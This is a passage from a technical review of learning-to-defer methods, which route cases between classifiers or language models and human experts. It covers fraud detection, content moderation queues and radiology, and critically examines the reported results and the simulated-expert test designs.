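Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million bank account applications generated from anonymised real ones. Of the generated applications, 1.1% are fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF assigned only those. The tests covered six scenarios, which combined two settings of the flagging model with three weightings of errors. The model flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, and a missed fraud counted as much as about 88, 18 or 3.5 false alarms.

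Each scenario had its own team of nine synthetic analysts. Their chances of missing a fraud or raising a false alarm depended on the details of the application and the alert model's score, so they were more realistic than experts who are perfect on some classes and guess on others. The training record contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst. Alerts were assigned at random, so the record wasn't distorted by the best analysts getting the hardest cases.

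For each scenario, the researchers combined five versions of the training record with five sets of limits. In one set, the nine analysts and the classifier each had to take a tenth of the alerts, and in the others their shares varied around a tenth. The OvA baseline used a separate model to score each analyst and sent each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if she had reached her limit. The table gives the average penalty for errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

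| Legitimate applications flagged | False alarms per missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | OvA | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% but do not name the baseline. The figures in the table give an average reduction of 8.8% against OvA and 12.6% against random assignment, so the baseline is probably OvA.

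In the first scenario, DeCCaF was barely better than random assignment, at 0.79 against 0.80 (lower is better), and beat it in only 14 of the 25 variations. The estimates of who would be right were worse than chance at ranking an analyst's correct decisions above her mistakes. They were also worse than chance in the other scenario with a ratio of 88, yet DeCCaF's advantage over OvA was largest there, at 15%. Alves and colleagues note that a system with poor estimates of the analysts can still gain by choosing the right alerts for the classifier.

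They conclude that modelling the team jointly helps, but the test does not isolate that benefit, because DeCCaF differed from OvA both in its estimates and in assigning the batch as a whole. The two sets of estimates were about equally good at ranking correct decisions above mistakes, so much of the gain may have come from the optimiser. Running the same optimiser on the OvA estimates would have separated the two effects.

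The test also provides little evidence about when to defer, because the classifier's share was fixed at about a tenth of the alerts, even if it would have been the best choice for more. Alves and colleagues chose this design to test whether the system could model every analyst, and they acknowledge that a real classifier could handle a virtually unlimited number of alerts.

A limit on the number of cases also assumes that an expert is as accurate on her last case as on her first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets an expert's accuracy vary with the number of cases she has already handled, and sets both a lower and an upper limit on her workload.

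### Cases that arrive one at a time

Batch optimisation requires all the cases to be available before anyone starts work. That may suit a bank that can hold applications until the end of the day, but an emergency department cannot delay reading a chest X-ray until the other cases arrive.

Suppose the four cases in the first example arrive in order, and each goes to the better of the experts who still have time. A takes cases 1 and 2, and the total is 3.15. If the hospital had already set A's price 0.10 above B's, perhaps using last month's cases, A would have skipped case 1 and the total would have been 3.40. A price can therefore replace knowledge of future cases, provided they resemble past ones.

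Wu and colleagues adjust the prices as cases arrive. Each expert has a counter that rises by one whenever she gets a case. After every case, no matter who took it, each counter falls by that expert's target share, but never below zero. Her price is the counter multiplied by a constant, which was 0.5 in most of their tests. In the example, both experts have a target share of one half and start with a price of zero. A takes case 1, and her price rises to 0.25. Her score on case 2 is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is still above B's 0.60, so she takes that case too and her price rises to 0.50. B gets case 3. Both prices are then 0.25, and A takes case 4.

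A has now taken three cases instead of two. The method controls long-run shares but lets an expert exceed her share for a while. With two decision-makers and these settings, neither can be more than eight cases over target, however many cases arrive. A moderation team could probably accept that, but a radiologist near the end of her shift might not have time for eight more films. A larger constant keeps the shares closer to target, but the penalty then influences assignments more than the experts' skills do, and assignments become nearly random.

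The system also learned each decision-maker's accuracy as it went along. On eight datasets, its error rate was between 0.6 and 10.7 percentage points lower than that of random assignment with the same shares. All but one of the decision-makers were classifiers or language models. On bank marketing data, waiting for batches of 100 cases modestly reduced the error further. Much larger batches increased the error because the system had to wait longer for feedback. Wu and colleagues assume that the correct answer arrives as soon as a case, or a batch, is finished, and that all mistakes cost the same.

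### Congested experts

In many systems, deferred cases wait in a queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds create long delays when many borderline posts arrive and waste reviewers' time when few do. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the model exceeds the loss from the extra congestion, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

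*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a queue served by human experts. Each of the model's answers comes with a confidence level, but how often answers at each level are right is unknown at first. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each deferred question, and each question waiting in the queue.

The optimal policy defers a question if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for deferring, which includes the waiting it causes and so rises with the queue. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. If the queue is empty when the last question arrives, that question would wait about 1.9 rounds on average, so the penalty for deferring it is about 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. The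 system should defer it only if the model is less than 69% likely to be right. If four questions are already waiting, the new one would wait about 13.3 rounds, the penalty for deferring it rises to 0.65, and the threshold falls to 35%. Earlier in the run, the threshold can only be lower, because the new question may also delay later ones.

The model's accuracy is hard to learn because the system gets feedback on an answer only after it defers the question and an expert deals with it. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, but its first three reviewed answers are all right, which has a 12.5% chance. A system that relies on this observed average will accept every later answer at that level, so it will get no more feedback to correct the estimate. The proposed method, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the observed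 average as reviews come in. It therefore defers more at first, but less when the queue is long.

The main result bounds regret, which is how much worse the method does in total than a policy that is given the true accuracies and faces the same queue. If those accuracies are clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the worst case it grows roughly with the square root, so after four times as many questions the average regret per question is about half as large. The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better in general.

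The tests used mathematical and medical questions. The system generated 20 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as its confidence. On the medical questions, this confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. A policy that treated the share as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the method. On the mathematical questions, the share was more informative and the same policy was competitive.

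In both the theory and the tests, the experts form a single pool and are always right, so the method decides only when to defer, not which expert to choose. If the experts differed, each would need a separate queue and a separate penalty for deferring to her, and the system could no longer treat every expert's answer as correct when estimating the model's accuracy.

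## What do tests with real annotators and clinicians show?

To learn which expert to ask, a policy needs past cases that record who gave each answer, and few datasets include that record. In CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, software extracted the training labels from radiology reports. Radiologists labelled the validation and test X-rays, but those cover only 700 patients. Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CheXpert with a simulated expert that is right with probability p if the X-ray shows a support device, such as a pacemaker, and with probability q if it doesn't.

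Collecting answers from real annotators is also expensive. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) presents a benchmark of ten image datasets with several labels per image. It includes no dataset larger than 15,000 images and no task with hundreds of classes, because labelling them would have cost too much. This helps explain why researchers simulate the experts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 100 and 1,000 classes.

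Hemmer and colleagues point out that nobody can trace Galaxy Zoo's human labels to individual people, so a single "expert" in Verma and colleagues' galaxy test may combine many people's answers.

### Gains built into the simulation

Many synthetic experts are perfect on some classes and guess on the rest. In one test by Hemmer and colleagues, the system sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups, which contain 100 narrower classes. Each of two experts was perfect on 90 of these classes and guessed among the 20 groups on the other ten, so each was right on 90.5% of photographs. If both know the same 90 classes, it doesn't matter which one gets a photograph, but if the simulation has each expert know the ten classes that the other doesn't, a policy that recognises the classes can reach 100%, 9.5 points more than either expert alone.

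Real experts' mistakes depend on the individual image as well as its class. Suppose a model is unsure about 20 out of 100 melanomas and would get ten of those 20 right. A synthetic expert who is right on a random 80% of melanomas would get 16 of them right, so deferring the 20 to that expert gains six correct answers. A dermatologist who is also right on 80 of the 100 may find the same 20 difficult. If she gets only eight of them right, and 72 of the other 80, deferring the 20 to her loses two correct answers. Real experts also make some of the same mistakes as each other, as the crowdworkers' majority votes showed, and may answer differently on another day.

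### Eight annotators and three pathologists

*When More Experts Hurt* uses recorded human answers from two datasets. On MiceBone, the researchers trained policies on 5,697 microscope images in three classes and tested them on 1,543. Each team was the first two, four, six or eight annotators on a fixed list. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) reports that the annotators were 84% to 86% accurate.

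On Chaoyang, the three pathologists are right on 87%, 91% and 99% of images. The researchers left out the most accurate one. To make larger teams, they added six simulated experts with the same settings as the two remaining pathologists, and generated the simulated experts' answers independently.

The table gives the system's error and, in brackets, the share of images it deferred. PiCCE is the paper's own loss, which rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert on each case. It has softmax and OvA versions.

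| Loss | MiceBone, 2 experts | MiceBone, 8 experts | Chaoyang, 2 experts | Chaoyang, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.2% (39%) | 16.7% (56%) | 1.3% (46%) | 3.4% (59%) |
| PiCCE, softmax version | 15.2% (31%) | 13.4% (39%) | 1.2% (37%) | 2.0% (49%) |
| OvA | 14.9% (28%) | 16.7% (42%) | 1.5% (68%) | 2.5% (87%) |
| PiCCE, OvA version | 14.1% (17%) | 13.0% (40%) | 1.5% (62%) | 1.0% (80%) |

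When the MiceBone team grew from two to eight annotators, the softmax method made about 24 more mistakes on the test images, while the softmax version of PiCCE made about 29 fewer. All eight annotators are about equally accurate, so weaker newcomers do not explain the softmax method's extra mistakes. But the annotators were always added in the same order, and each figure is an average of only three runs, so the effect might have been larger or smaller with other annotators.

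Adding real annotators also did less harm than adding simulated experts. Going from four to eight annotators on MiceBone raised the OvA error by 1.7 points. In the same paper, going from four to eight simulated dog-breed experts on ImageNet raised it by 6.9 points. The tasks differ in many ways, but simulation may exaggerate failures as well as gains.

One of the eight MiceBone annotators was right on 86.3% of the test images, so asking her about every image would have given a lower error (13.7%) than the softmax and OvA policies with all eight annotators. PiCCE beat her by 0.3 percentage points in its softmax version and 0.6 in its OvA version, or about five and ten images. This comparison slightly favours her, because she was picked using the test images. PiCCE's main benefit was that people had to label only about 40% of the images.

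The Chaoyang errors are surprisingly low and need checking before anyone relies on them. With eight experts, the OvA version of PiCCE deferred 80% of the images and had a total error of 1.0%, so the experts must have been right on at least 98.7% of the images they received. Experts who average 87% and 91% could achieve this only if the policy almost never gave them the images they get wrong. The pathologist with 99% accuracy would fit the figures better, but the appendix lists her as excluded.

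Even if the figures are correct, the simulated experts limit what the test can show. If they are exactly as accurate as the two pathologists on every image, the optimal rule gains nothing from them, and the test measures only how much redundant experts disrupt training. The error rose with both softmax versions, though less with PiCCE.

Results on two datasets are also limited evidence for choosing a loss. *Is one annotation enough?* compares 20 algorithms for learning from uncertain labels and finds that the dataset affected the results more than the algorithm did. The benchmark does not include deferral, but it is a reason to expect different results on other images.

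### Teams of annotators on CIFAR-10H

Montreuil and colleagues tested six losses on CIFAR-10H with randomly chosen teams of 5, 10 or 20 people. They trained only a final layer for classification and deferral on top of an already trained image network, using 6,000 photographs, and tested it on another 2,000. Only their own loss, called decoupled, keeps the outputs for classes and experts separate. The table gives system accuracy, averaged over five random teams of each size.

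| Loss | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people | Deferred, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 47% |
| OvA | 95.9% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 67% |
| PiCCE | 95.4% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 60% |
| Softmax | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 82% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.9% | nearly 100% |
| Loss from *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* | 95.0% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Model alone | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.8% | 0% |

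Sending every photograph to a person raised accuracy from 89% to about 95%. Keeping some photographs for the model and choosing people differently added at most another 1.3 points. Results varied between teams, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the small differences between losses are uncertain. The number of photographs sent to people differed much more between losses.

System accuracy also hid some badly trained models. With the asymmetric softmax and 20 people, the model's own accuracy averaged 47% and varied widely between runs. The system was still right on 95% of photographs because people labelled almost all of them. If those people had been unavailable, the system would have had no reliable fallback.

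About 98% of the answers in this test are simulated. Each person had labelled about 200 of the 10,000 photographs, and Montreuil and colleagues filled in the rest with predictions based on smoothed class frequencies. Frequencies alone would be right only about 10% of the time, so the predictions presumably also used each photograph's correct class. If so, the test is closer to one with synthetic experts whose accuracy depends only on the class.

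Bary and colleagues avoided this problem by using only people's actual answers, and their method beat the most accurate available person by about half a point. Montreuil and colleagues report no result for always asking the best member of each team, so their test does not show how much choosing among people contributed.

### Correct labels from the same readers

Tests with real clinicians often lack a correct answer that is independent of the clinicians. In the Chaoyang dataset, the correct label is the majority vote of the three pathologists themselves, which favours all three over the model.

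Suppose three readers and a model are each right on 80% of films with two possible findings, and their errors are independent. If the readers' majority vote is used as the label, each reader matches it on 84% of films and the model on 74%. A policy trained on these labels would defer every film, although the readers are no better than the model. The gap will be smaller if the model learns some of the readers' habits from the labels.

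A more elaborate way of combining answers does not remove the bias. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical images and can defer individual regions to an expert. Some of its tests use outlines drawn by three clinicians. STAPLE, which builds a reference from such outlines, accounts for each clinician's estimated reliability, but the reference still favours the tested clinicians if their own outlines contributed to it.

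On the NIH chest X-rays, where radiologists adjudicated the reference labels, Hemmer and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than both the best individual radiologist and a classifier working alone. Their loss, a weighted blend, can evidently produce such a gain on one dataset even though it is not consistent.

### Differences among radiologists

Choosing which radiologist to defer to matters only if radiologists differ. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. A model was better than 78% of them at ranking patients with a condition above patients without it, and its probability estimates had smaller errors than those of 90% of them.

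The model did better than most radiologists, but 10% to 22% of them, depending on the measure, did at least as well, though some of them probably did so by luck. A hospital that compared the model with the average radiologist might defer no cases and miss what its best radiologists could add.

The talk also reported that errors fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident. This condition determines when to show the model's prediction to a radiologist who has already looked at the case, so a deferral policy cannot use it to choose who reads the case.

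### Records from a hospital

In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023), Sanchez, Alford and colleagues analysed records from DrAid, a chest X-ray tool in use at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam. The radiologist sees the tool's findings before completing the report. Across 9,775 patients, the average disagreement between the tool and the final report was 6.5% per finding.

A low disagreement rate can hide serious errors. The tool missed every pneumonia case recorded in the final reports, but the disagreement rate for pneumonia was only 0.1% because there were so few cases.

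The records provide almost no evidence about which radiologist should read a film, because one person labelled more than 99% of the cases. She had also seen the tool's findings, so her reports are not an independent check on it.

Sanchez and colleagues also simulated a workflow in which another model predicts disagreements and points the radiologist to them. They estimated that this would reduce her workload by 4.8%, even with second readings for 5% of disagreements on urgent findings. The estimate assumes that the other model detects 80% of disagreements and raises false alarms on 3% of the remaining findings. The researchers also guessed, rather than measured, how much attention each finding takes.

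### How deferral could change experts' behaviour

These tests all relied on past answers. None used a policy to send new cases to people, so they can't show how people would react to the cases a policy gives them.

Suppose a doctor catches 80% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. The policy sends her films, 40% of which show a collapse. If she reads them as before, she is right on 89%. But she may come to expect a collapse and report more borderline films as positive. If she then catches 90% of collapses but clears only 80% of the other patients, her accuracy falls to 84%. If the model's confidence is 0.87, a policy based on her past answers would still defer these films to her, although the model would now do better. She could also improve, for example by taking more time over films she knows are difficult.

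Readers may also be influenced by knowing why they were sent a film. For second opinions, Sanchez and colleagues suggest asking only whether the patient has a specific condition, without revealing what the model or the first reader thought. The second reader would get both positive and negative examples. A deferral system could do the same and mix in some randomly chosen films.

Testing a policy on experts' past answers can't measure fatigue the policy would cause. The policy can send one pathologist hundreds of images in a row, but her recorded answers will be the same as if it had sent her only ten.

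A hospital could measure these effects by randomly assigning new films to the policy or to its usual rota, then having other readers determine the correct findings without knowing which group each film came from. If the usual rota is right on 86% of films, the trial would need about 4,400 films per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 88%, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Detecting an improvement of half a percentage point, similar to the gains over the best person on MiceBone and CIFAR-10H, would take about 74,000 films per group.
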